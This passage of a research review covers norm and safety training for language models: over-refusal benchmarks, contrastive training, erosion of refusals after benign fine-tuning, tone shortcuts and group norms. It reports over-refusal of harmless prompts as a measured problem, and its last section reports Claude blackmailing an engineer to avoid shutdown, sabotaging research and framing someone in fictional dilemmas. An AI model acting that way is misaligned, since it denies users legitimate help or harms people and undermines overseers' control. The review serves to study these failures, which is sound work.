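OR-Bench supplies 1,319 harmless prompts that a language model generated from toxic words. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Quality" is how often, in percent, GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's answers to those of the plain SFT model, so 50 means no difference.

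| Training | OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | Safe replies to toxic prompts (%) | Quality (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 34 | 95 | 50.0 |
| SFT with harmless-looking prompts added | 53 | 95 | 49.9 |
| Contrastive stage, then SFT | 71 | 94 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then SCANS | 50 | 94 | 45.5 |
| SFT, then Surgical | 71 | 93 | 35.7 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that model's SFT data included the same XSTest prompts, with good answers. By that comparison, about half of the 37-point gain over plain SFT comes from adding the prompts, and the rest comes from using them contrastively. For Llama-3-8B, adding the prompts to SFT left the share of answered prompts at 59%, and the contrastive stage raised it to 85%. These results are better evidence for a contrastive stage than any from the n-pair experiments.

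The comparison still isn't perfectly even. The contrastive stage uses 500 toxic prompts that the SFT models never see. It also gives the harmless-looking prompts much more weight, because a sampler balances the two kinds of prompt, whereas harmless-looking prompts make up only about 1% of the SFT data. The SFT model with the added prompts still refused 26% of the XSTest questions it had been trained to answer, which suggests that these prompts had too little weight in SFT. The paper does not test SFT with more copies of them.

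For the same reason, XSTest results are weak evidence of how the model handles new prompts. The contrastive stage raised the share of answered XSTest prompts from 66% to 93%, but all of those prompts were in the training data. On three further benchmarks with new prompts, the gains over plain SFT were 7 to 11 points, much smaller than on OR-Bench.

SCANS and Surgical, the other two methods in the table, adjust the model's internal vectors as it generates text, without changing its parameters. With Surgical, the model answered as many OR-Bench prompts as with the contrastive method, but the quality of its answers fell sharply. With SCANS, Llama-3-8B answered 86% of the prompts, one percentage point more than with the contrastive method, but its safety was 88% rather than 91%.

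The contrastive stage can also hurt performance. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another science test. Qwen2.5-7B unexpectedly rose from 51% to 59% on ARC-Challenge, so the effect on knowledge varies by model. Extending the stage from three passes through the data to five lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's quality from 51.8% to 44.3%.

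The best settings are somewhat uncertain because the 1.5B model scores 83% on OR-Bench in the main results, but what seems to be the same model scores 93% in the tests of training length and data mix. If 83% is correct, three passes are only slightly better than one, which gave 80%. The researchers counted refusals using a list of refusal phrases, but the contrastive version's advantage over plain SFT does not depend on that method. When they repeated the count on the 1.5B model with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges, the contrastive version still led by 10 and 15 points.

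The method in *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works only during generation, so it takes less compute than fine-tuning. It compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without an extreme safety instruction in the prompt to identify tokens that lead to a refusal, then makes those tokens more or less likely depending on the request. Across five benchmarks, it reduced refusals of harmless-looking requests by an average of 10.35% and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones.

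These results all concern when to refuse, and the contrastive stage compares prompts, not replies. It could at most help the model recognise that the plan in the remark about the clerk is dishonest. The benchmark would count "That's a good idea" as a success on a harmless prompt because it isn't a refusal. A similar stage might still help norm training if it separated remarks that call for an objection from innocent ones that resemble them, such as a plan to keep twenty dollars that an aunt gave the speaker.

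### Separating whole conversations

Simko and colleagues apply a triplet loss to the internal vectors of a prompt and its reply together. Training keeps the vectors of harmless conversations close to their positions in the original model. It moves the vectors of harmful conversations away from their original positions and towards a common average, which makes it hard for the model to write a detailed harmful answer. Another loss term keeps the model's next-token probabilities for harmless conversations near their original values.

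On Llama 3 8B, this method withstood attempts to bypass the model's safeguards better than two earlier methods that also alter internal vectors. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 74.3%, whereas one of the earlier methods lowered it to 49.1%. The results on a Mistral model were weaker. Simko and colleagues warn that the model may produce incoherent text if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge would rarely reveal this problem, because few of their questions look harmful.

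The method takes replies into account, unlike the contrastive stage before SFT. But it gives harmful conversations similar vectors, which encourages uniform replies such as warnings and refusals, whereas a good answer about the clerk's twenty dollars has to address that particular plan.

### Data, computing and tuning

| Method | Safety data | Extra computing | Main settings to tune | Over-refusal |
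| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT with safe replies | A few hundred toxic prompts with safe replies | Almost none | Number of examples | Rises with safety |
| TA-SFT | 100 to 1,000 harmful replies from the model | A round of SFT to produce the replies | Weight of the penalty | Same balance as SFT |
| Contrastive stage, then SFT | 750 prompts without replies, plus 1,000 refusals | Under a minute | Layer, length of training, mix of prompts | Much lower |
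| Triplet loss on conversations | 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples | Up to 12 hours on one GPU | Weights, margins, distance measures | Not among the main tests |

The contrastive stage takes little time, and the SFT that follows takes about 20 minutes. The contrastive stage needs more memory than SFT, about 80 gigabytes instead of 50 for the larger models, because it updates all the parameters while SFT uses LoRA. The researchers expect that LoRA would work for the contrastive stage as well.

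The harmless-looking prompts may be harder to obtain. People wrote and checked those in XSTest by hand. Lu and colleagues tried 3,335 automatically generated ones without success, which suggests that quantity alone does not help. A few hundred refusals and plain SFT are enough for a developer who only wants to stop harmful answers. The contrastive stage is worthwhile when refusals of harmless requests are a serious problem.

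The case for a contrastive loss on replies is weaker. On its own, Stable Alignment's contrastive loss barely improved answers to ordinary questions. None of these experiments compares otherwise identical models trained on prosocial replies with and without a contrastive loss.

### Later fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and this can undo its safety training even if the new data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further SFT on 256 or 10,000 safety examples, after which it answered none of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests it answered afterwards.

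| Safety examples | Type of later fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | All parameters | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| 256 | LoRA | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 | All parameters | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| 10,000 | LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 |

Using forty times as much safety data reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. The results for full fine-tuning may overstate how much harmless data weakens safety, because the training was harsh enough to damage other abilities too. In the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63% to 47%. With LoRA, accuracy did not fall and the model stayed much safer, though it became less safe as the amount of harmless data grew.

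The lost refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In the model with 10,000 safety examples, forcing replies to begin with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing.

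If this explanation is right, a contrastive stage in the middle layers would probably not protect refusals. The distinction it teaches might survive, but the model learns to act on it through ordinary SFT, in the layers where the damage occurs. If the distinction does survive, it might make refusals easier to restore without bringing back over-refusal.

Guo and colleagues did not test any model with a contrastive stage, and neither *Discern Truth from Falsehood* nor Simko and colleagues report results after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Das and Srihari followed their training on problematic remarks with casual conversation, but they kept the contrastive loss and the unsocial samples throughout. So their results do not show whether the model would still object to keeping the twenty dollars after a developer fine-tuned it on customer-service dialogues, for example. The safest course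 for that developer is to mix some safety examples into the new data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. For a prosocial chatbot, those examples would have to include objections and questions as well as refusals.

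## What contrastive training on norms can and cannot teach

A contrastive loss depends only on the differences between the scores of replies to the same conversation. Das and Srihari subtract one reply's cosine similarity from another's, so adding 0.2 to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged. In a softmax loss, adding an amount $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels:

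$$\frac{\exp(s^+ + c)}{\exp(s^+ + c) + \sum_i \exp(s_i + c)} = \frac{\exp(s^+)}{\exp(s^+) + \sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

Contrastive training can teach a model to rank replies, but not how similar a reply must be to the conversation to be acceptable. The loss stays the same if every candidate reply's similarity shifts by the same amount, and that amount can differ between conversations. For example, suppose one model gives "That's a bad idea" and "That's a good idea" cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with the remark about the clerk, and another gives them 0.1 and 0. Both models have the same loss. A chatbot that should hand over to a person when none of its candidates is good enough therefore needs another way to judge that, such as a classifier.

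Das and Srihari choose the final reply by multiplying each reply's cosine by its prosocial score, so adding the same amount to every cosine can change which reply wins. If one reply has a prosocial score of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.3, and another has a score of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.6, the products are 0.27 and 0.30, and the less prosocial reply wins. If both cosines were 0.3 higher, the products would be 0.54 and 0.45, and the more prosocial reply would win. The contrastive loss is the same in both cases, so it does not favour the more prosocial choice.

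The loss also does not directly determine the score of a reply outside the candidate pool. If the pool for the clerk conversation holds only "That's a bad idea", "That's a good idea" and "Nice, free money!", a model could rank "Could you give it back?" above or below all three without changing the loss. In practice, the model will score the question by its resemblance to replies it has seen, so the score depends on which features the model used to tell those replies apart.

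### Tone as a shortcut

If most positives express disapproval and most negatives agree with the speaker, a model can separate them by tone without learning the norm. In a simplified model, a reply's score is $a$ times its tone plus $b$ times its fit with the norm of honesty. Fit is 1 if the reply matches the norm and −1 if it doesn't. Tone is 3 for disapproval and −3 for approval, a wider range because tone is probably easier to detect. The table adds a second speaker, who plans to return the twenty dollars.

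| Speaker's plan | Reply | Tone | Fit with norm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the money | "That's a bad idea" | 3 | 1 | $3a + b$ |
| Keep the money | "That's a good idea" | −3 | −1 | $-3a - b$ |
| Return the money | "That's a bad idea" | 3 | −1 | $3a - b$ |
| Return the money | "That's a good idea" | −3 | 1 | $-3a + b$ |

If training includes only speakers who plan something dishonest, the good reply leads by $6a + 2b$, and the loss depends only on that sum. A model that scores replies by tone alone ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) therefore has the same loss as one that scores them by the norm alone ($a = 0$, $b = 3$). Ordinary training favours tone because each step raises $a$ three times as much as $b$, so if both start at zero, $a$ always equals $3b$. When a speaker then plans to return the money, "That's a bad idea" scores $8b$ and "That's a good idea" scores $-8b$, so the model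 ranks objecting to the honest plan above approving of it.

Real data are less one-sided. Das and Srihari's second stage uses casual conversations, where the right reply is often warm or approving. This should weaken the link between disapproval and a high rank. No one seems to have measured how much models trained on norm labels rely on tone, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reviews several cases in which preference training rewarded features that predict the labels but don't reflect quality. The best-known example is response length, which researchers have tried to penalise in the loss or separate from quality in the reward model. For DPO, the review cites an analysis that attributes the problem partly to how strongly the irrelevant feature correlates with the relevant one in the training pairs. In the clerk example, tone is the irrelevant feature,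 and it correlates with the norm, which is the relevant one.

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be, using a controlled experiment on rating image quality. Its models were trained by reinforcement learning with an extra cue in the prompt, such as a numerical hint or the length of the text. When the cue matched human ratings in training, the models' rank correlation with those ratings rose by 0.026 to 0.069 on tests where the cue still matched, so an ordinary test would have shown an improvement. When the cue was a description of the image's source, reversing it lowered the correlation from 0.881 to −0.027. Models trained with cues unrelated to the ratings stayed between 0.814 and 0.825 throughout. Cues that don't describe quality, such as text length, also misled the models, though less. Disapproval in a reply seems closer to the cues that directly indicate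 quality, which had the strongest effect, although the experiment did not use a contrastive loss.

### Whether harder negatives help

Hard negatives are the usual way to stop a model from learning shortcuts, and they raised scores considerably in the search experiments that Wischounig and colleagues reviewed. For norms, their value depends on how the negative differs from the positive. If the positive is "That's a bad idea" and the negative is "That's a good idea", only one word changes, but the two differ in tone as well as in their fit with the norm. Training on this pair stops a model from relying on topic or length, but the model can still rely on tone.

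To break the link with tone, developers have to change the conversation. When the speaker plans to return the money, the same two replies swap labels, and the good one leads by $-6a + 2b$. With equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, the updates to $a$ cancel at the start and only $b$ grows. Under a margin loss, even a few swapped pairs can be enough. The common pairs soon reach their margin and stop contributing, while the swapped pairs keep contributing until $-6a + 2b$ reaches the margin, which requires $b$ to be larger than $3a$. Mislabelled pairs would keep contributing in the same way. In losses on probabilities, replies this similar also risk likelihood displacement.

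Another remedy is to train on ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ in the irrelevant feature. "That's a bad idea" and "Could you give it back?" are both acceptable answers to the speaker with the twenty dollars, but only the first sounds disapproving. Training the model to score them equally lowers its reliance on tone. Because a developer can use only a limited number of ties, *Selective Tie Learning* proposes choosing those that would most reduce reliance on the irrelevant feature.

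These remedies are well motivated, but no published experiment appears to have compared ordinary negatives with minimally different ones on norm-labelled replies. Training a model to ignore a cue can also make it ignore the cue when it is useful. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports on training meant to keep hints in a prompt from swaying models. With one method, Gemma-2-2B's rate of following wrong hints fell from 0.57 to 0.05, but its rate of following correct hints also fell, from 0.62 to 0.06. A model trained to disregard tone might likewise give a grieving speaker a correct but cold reply.

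### When norms conflict

Someone tells the chatbot, "I told my friend I loved her awful haircut." Honesty favours "You should have told her the truth", and kindness favours "That was nice of you." If labellers disagree about which is better, the training data will contain the pair in both orders. Let $p$ be the share who prefer the first reply and $d$ its lead in score. The softmax loss for two replies is then

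$$p \log(1 + e^{-d}) + (1-p)\log(1 + e^{d})$$

which is lowest at $d = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The margin loss behaves differently:

| Share preferring the first reply | Best lead, softmax loss | Best lead, margin loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | Anything from $-m$ to $m$ |
| 60% | 0.41 | $m$ |
| 90% | 2.20 | $m$ |
| 100% | Grows without limit | $m$ or more |

With the margin loss, a majority of 60% produces the same lead as one of 90%. The softmax loss preserves the size of the majority, but the model can't distinguish a disputed norm from a small difference in quality that everyone perceives. Das and Srihari's method discards the disagreement even earlier, because one classifier gives each reply a single score.

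The right trade-off can also depend on what is at stake. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. If the agent adds up the two goals with fixed weights, a sufficiently valuable task will always outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. The same could happen if a chatbot weighed comfort against honesty. In an invented example, honesty counts for 5 points, and the chatbot approves of the speaker's plan with probability $1/(1 + e^{5-k})$, where $k$ is the value of comforting the speaker. At $k = 2$, it approves 5% of the time. If the speaker adds that the twenty dollars will buy medicine for a sick child, $k$ might rise to 10, and the chatbot would then approve 99% of the time.

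Contrastive training can teach a neural network to make different trade-offs in different kinds of conversation if the pairs include enough of each kind. Brennan and colleagues show that a policy that learns from experience in each situation converges to the trade-offs its environment rewards. Later training that rewards only the task can undo this, more easily if the agent has a short memory. Where one violation would be disastrous, a fixed prohibition may be safer, although it can't adapt if the rule turns out to be wrong. Brennan and colleagues' proofs are about an idealised learner and their experiments use small networks, so the results may not carry over to language models.

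### Norms that vary between groups

Some norms hold only within a group, and no general label can capture them. One group of friends may answer bad news with a practical next step and find sympathy awkward, while another expects comfort. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests whether models can infer such a norm from a conversation. Each of its 38 invented group chats has 20 to 34 messages, including two or three exchanges that show the norm without stating it. The model answers the last message as a member of the group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judges whether the reply follows the norm. The model passes a scenario if at least two of its three replies do.

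The norms include not apologising for an obvious mistake, deflecting praise, answering yes-or-no questions with one word, and greeting bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. The researchers discarded scenarios in which a standard assistant complied without having seen any demonstrations, so the benchmark deliberately collects cases where default behaviour fails. The table gives the percentage of scenarios passed with an ordinary prompt and with one that mentions a possible "local pattern or norm":

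| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt mentioning a norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Average | 33.2 | 46.1 |

Two softer prompts, which asked the model to answer only the last message or to fit in with the group's habits, made no difference on average. The two best models could evidently infer most of the norms, but with an ordinary prompt they often replied in their usual manner. Gemini's gain of 47 points (95% interval 32 to 63) is large even allowing for the small number of scenarios. The judge was somewhat strict, passing 29% of 100 replies where a human checker passed 38%. The judge also came from the same family as one of the tested models,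 but a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, produced the same overall pattern.

General norm labels would probably make these scores worse. A classifier trained on ProsocialDialog would presumably rank sympathy above a diagnostic question in every group, and contrastive training would reinforce that order. A model could learn group norms from this loss if the anchor included the whole chat, since the same reply could then be a positive in one group and a negative in another. Das and Srihari's models receive only the previous turn, so they have no record of how the group behaves. But Winiarek and colleagues warn that a model that copies local norms will also copy harmful ones.

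### Telling a norm from a habit

A newcomer to a group also has to work out which habits are norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 arbitrary norms that a model could not have learned from its training data, such as beginning every message with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, which debated difficult exam questions with two copies of GPT-5-nano. If its message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response", so it could not use their reasoning.

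Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when a frontier model wrote the messages. The researchers then added a component that edits each message to fit the norm. One version made messages resemble the group's and complied about 61% of the time. A contrastive version received accepted messages and the newcomer's rejected ones in its prompt and had to infer the difference. It learned some norms well and others not at all. For example, with Qwen3 8B as the editor, it followed a norm of including an asterisk 79% of the time and a norm of including a star emoji 0% of the time.

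In the next experiment, members of the group also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. One editor correctly identified a required symbol but also listed three quirks as requirements. The contrastive version made the same mistake, though attending to rejections reduced the copying somewhat. Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and adding long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable studies copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell by more than half.

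This is another case of the shortcut problem, since a quirk that accompanies every accepted message predicts acceptance as well as the norm does. A newcomer that copies everything also never gets a message of its own accepted without the quirk, which is the evidence it needs. However, the contrast was in the prompt and no model's parameters changed, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn from a contrastive loss. The norms were also meaningless by design, but a model's training data already contains a great deal about honesty and money. That should help the model learn that the twenty dollars matters more than the tone of the reply.

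### Supplying the norm separately

Developers can also supply the norm in the prompt instead of training it into the answering model. Kim and colleagues did this in 2022 when they gave GPT-3 rules of thumb from Canary. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to infer the relevant cultural norms and pass them to a second model, whose parameters stay fixed. If someone asks for advice on sunscreen, for example, the first model may infer local expectations about clothing, and the second includes them in its answer.

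The norm generator, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained by SFT on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For 340 of the norms, the examples included one scenario in which nobody had acted yet, one in which someone followed the norm, and one in which someone broke it, and the generator had to recover the same norm from all three. Varying the conversation this way should discourage shortcuts, but the main comparisons don't test this because they don't include a generator trained without the variation.

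In the test, Qwen3.5-4B answered 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark on cultural norms. "Coverage" is the percentage of answers with at least one claim matching the reference norm, and "faithfulness" is the average share of an answer's normative claims that match it.

| Source of norms | Coverage | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| SFT of the answering model | 58.8 | 39.1 |
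| Untrained norm generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| NormCraft | 76.8 | 53.2 |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from writing out the norm, which an untrained generator does nearly as well as a trained one. When two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained generator with three examples scored 75% for coverage and NormCraft scored 73%, a difference well within chance. The comparison with SFT is uneven because NormCraft adds a 9-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion-parameter one. Still, SFT on open-ended answers lowered the answering model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of social knowledge from 94.0% to 83.5%, while NormCraft raised it to 97.7%.

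People can read and correct a written norm without retraining any model, which is harder to do when the norm is stored in a model's parameters. But the answering model has no good way to recognise a wrong norm. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system has no mechanism for resolving conflicts between norms. For the remark about the haircut, the generator could supply norms of both honesty and kindness, and the answering model would have to choose between them.

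### Transfer to new situations

The clearest recent evidence on how trained conduct carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had found that Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

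Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. For the next round, a model wrote the example answers with extra instructions in its prompt, on matters such as honesty and respect for rules, and these instructions were removed before training. The conduct in the examples was the same, but the answers more often explained the ethical reasons for it. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

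Training on three million tokens of advice to users had the same effect as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. In the advice data, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model helps them think it through, as a chatbot might with the speaker who wants to keep the twenty dollars. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, where training on near-copies of the test had not helped. The advice was much less effective when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), with a misconduct rate of 19%.

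Training on documents also worked. In another experiment, texts about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories related to blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

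Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about such training at the same company. He writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character tend to affect its behaviour only in limited settings. This is an overall judgement, not the result of one experiment, but it is seven months more recent and fits the weak effect of the 10,000 dilemmas. The success of the advice data may be the exception.

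Neither source tests an n-pair loss. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT, training on documents and reinforcement learning. Their results suggest a limit to yes-or-no norm labels, because the examples that lowered misconduct to 15% and those that lowered it to 3% would get the same label for good conduct. A contrastive loss could in principle teach the difference by ranking a reply with good reasons above one that only reaches the right verdict. Das and Srihari's ranking instead rewards words shared with a reference and a high probability of being "social", and "That's a bad idea" can score well on both without giving any reason.
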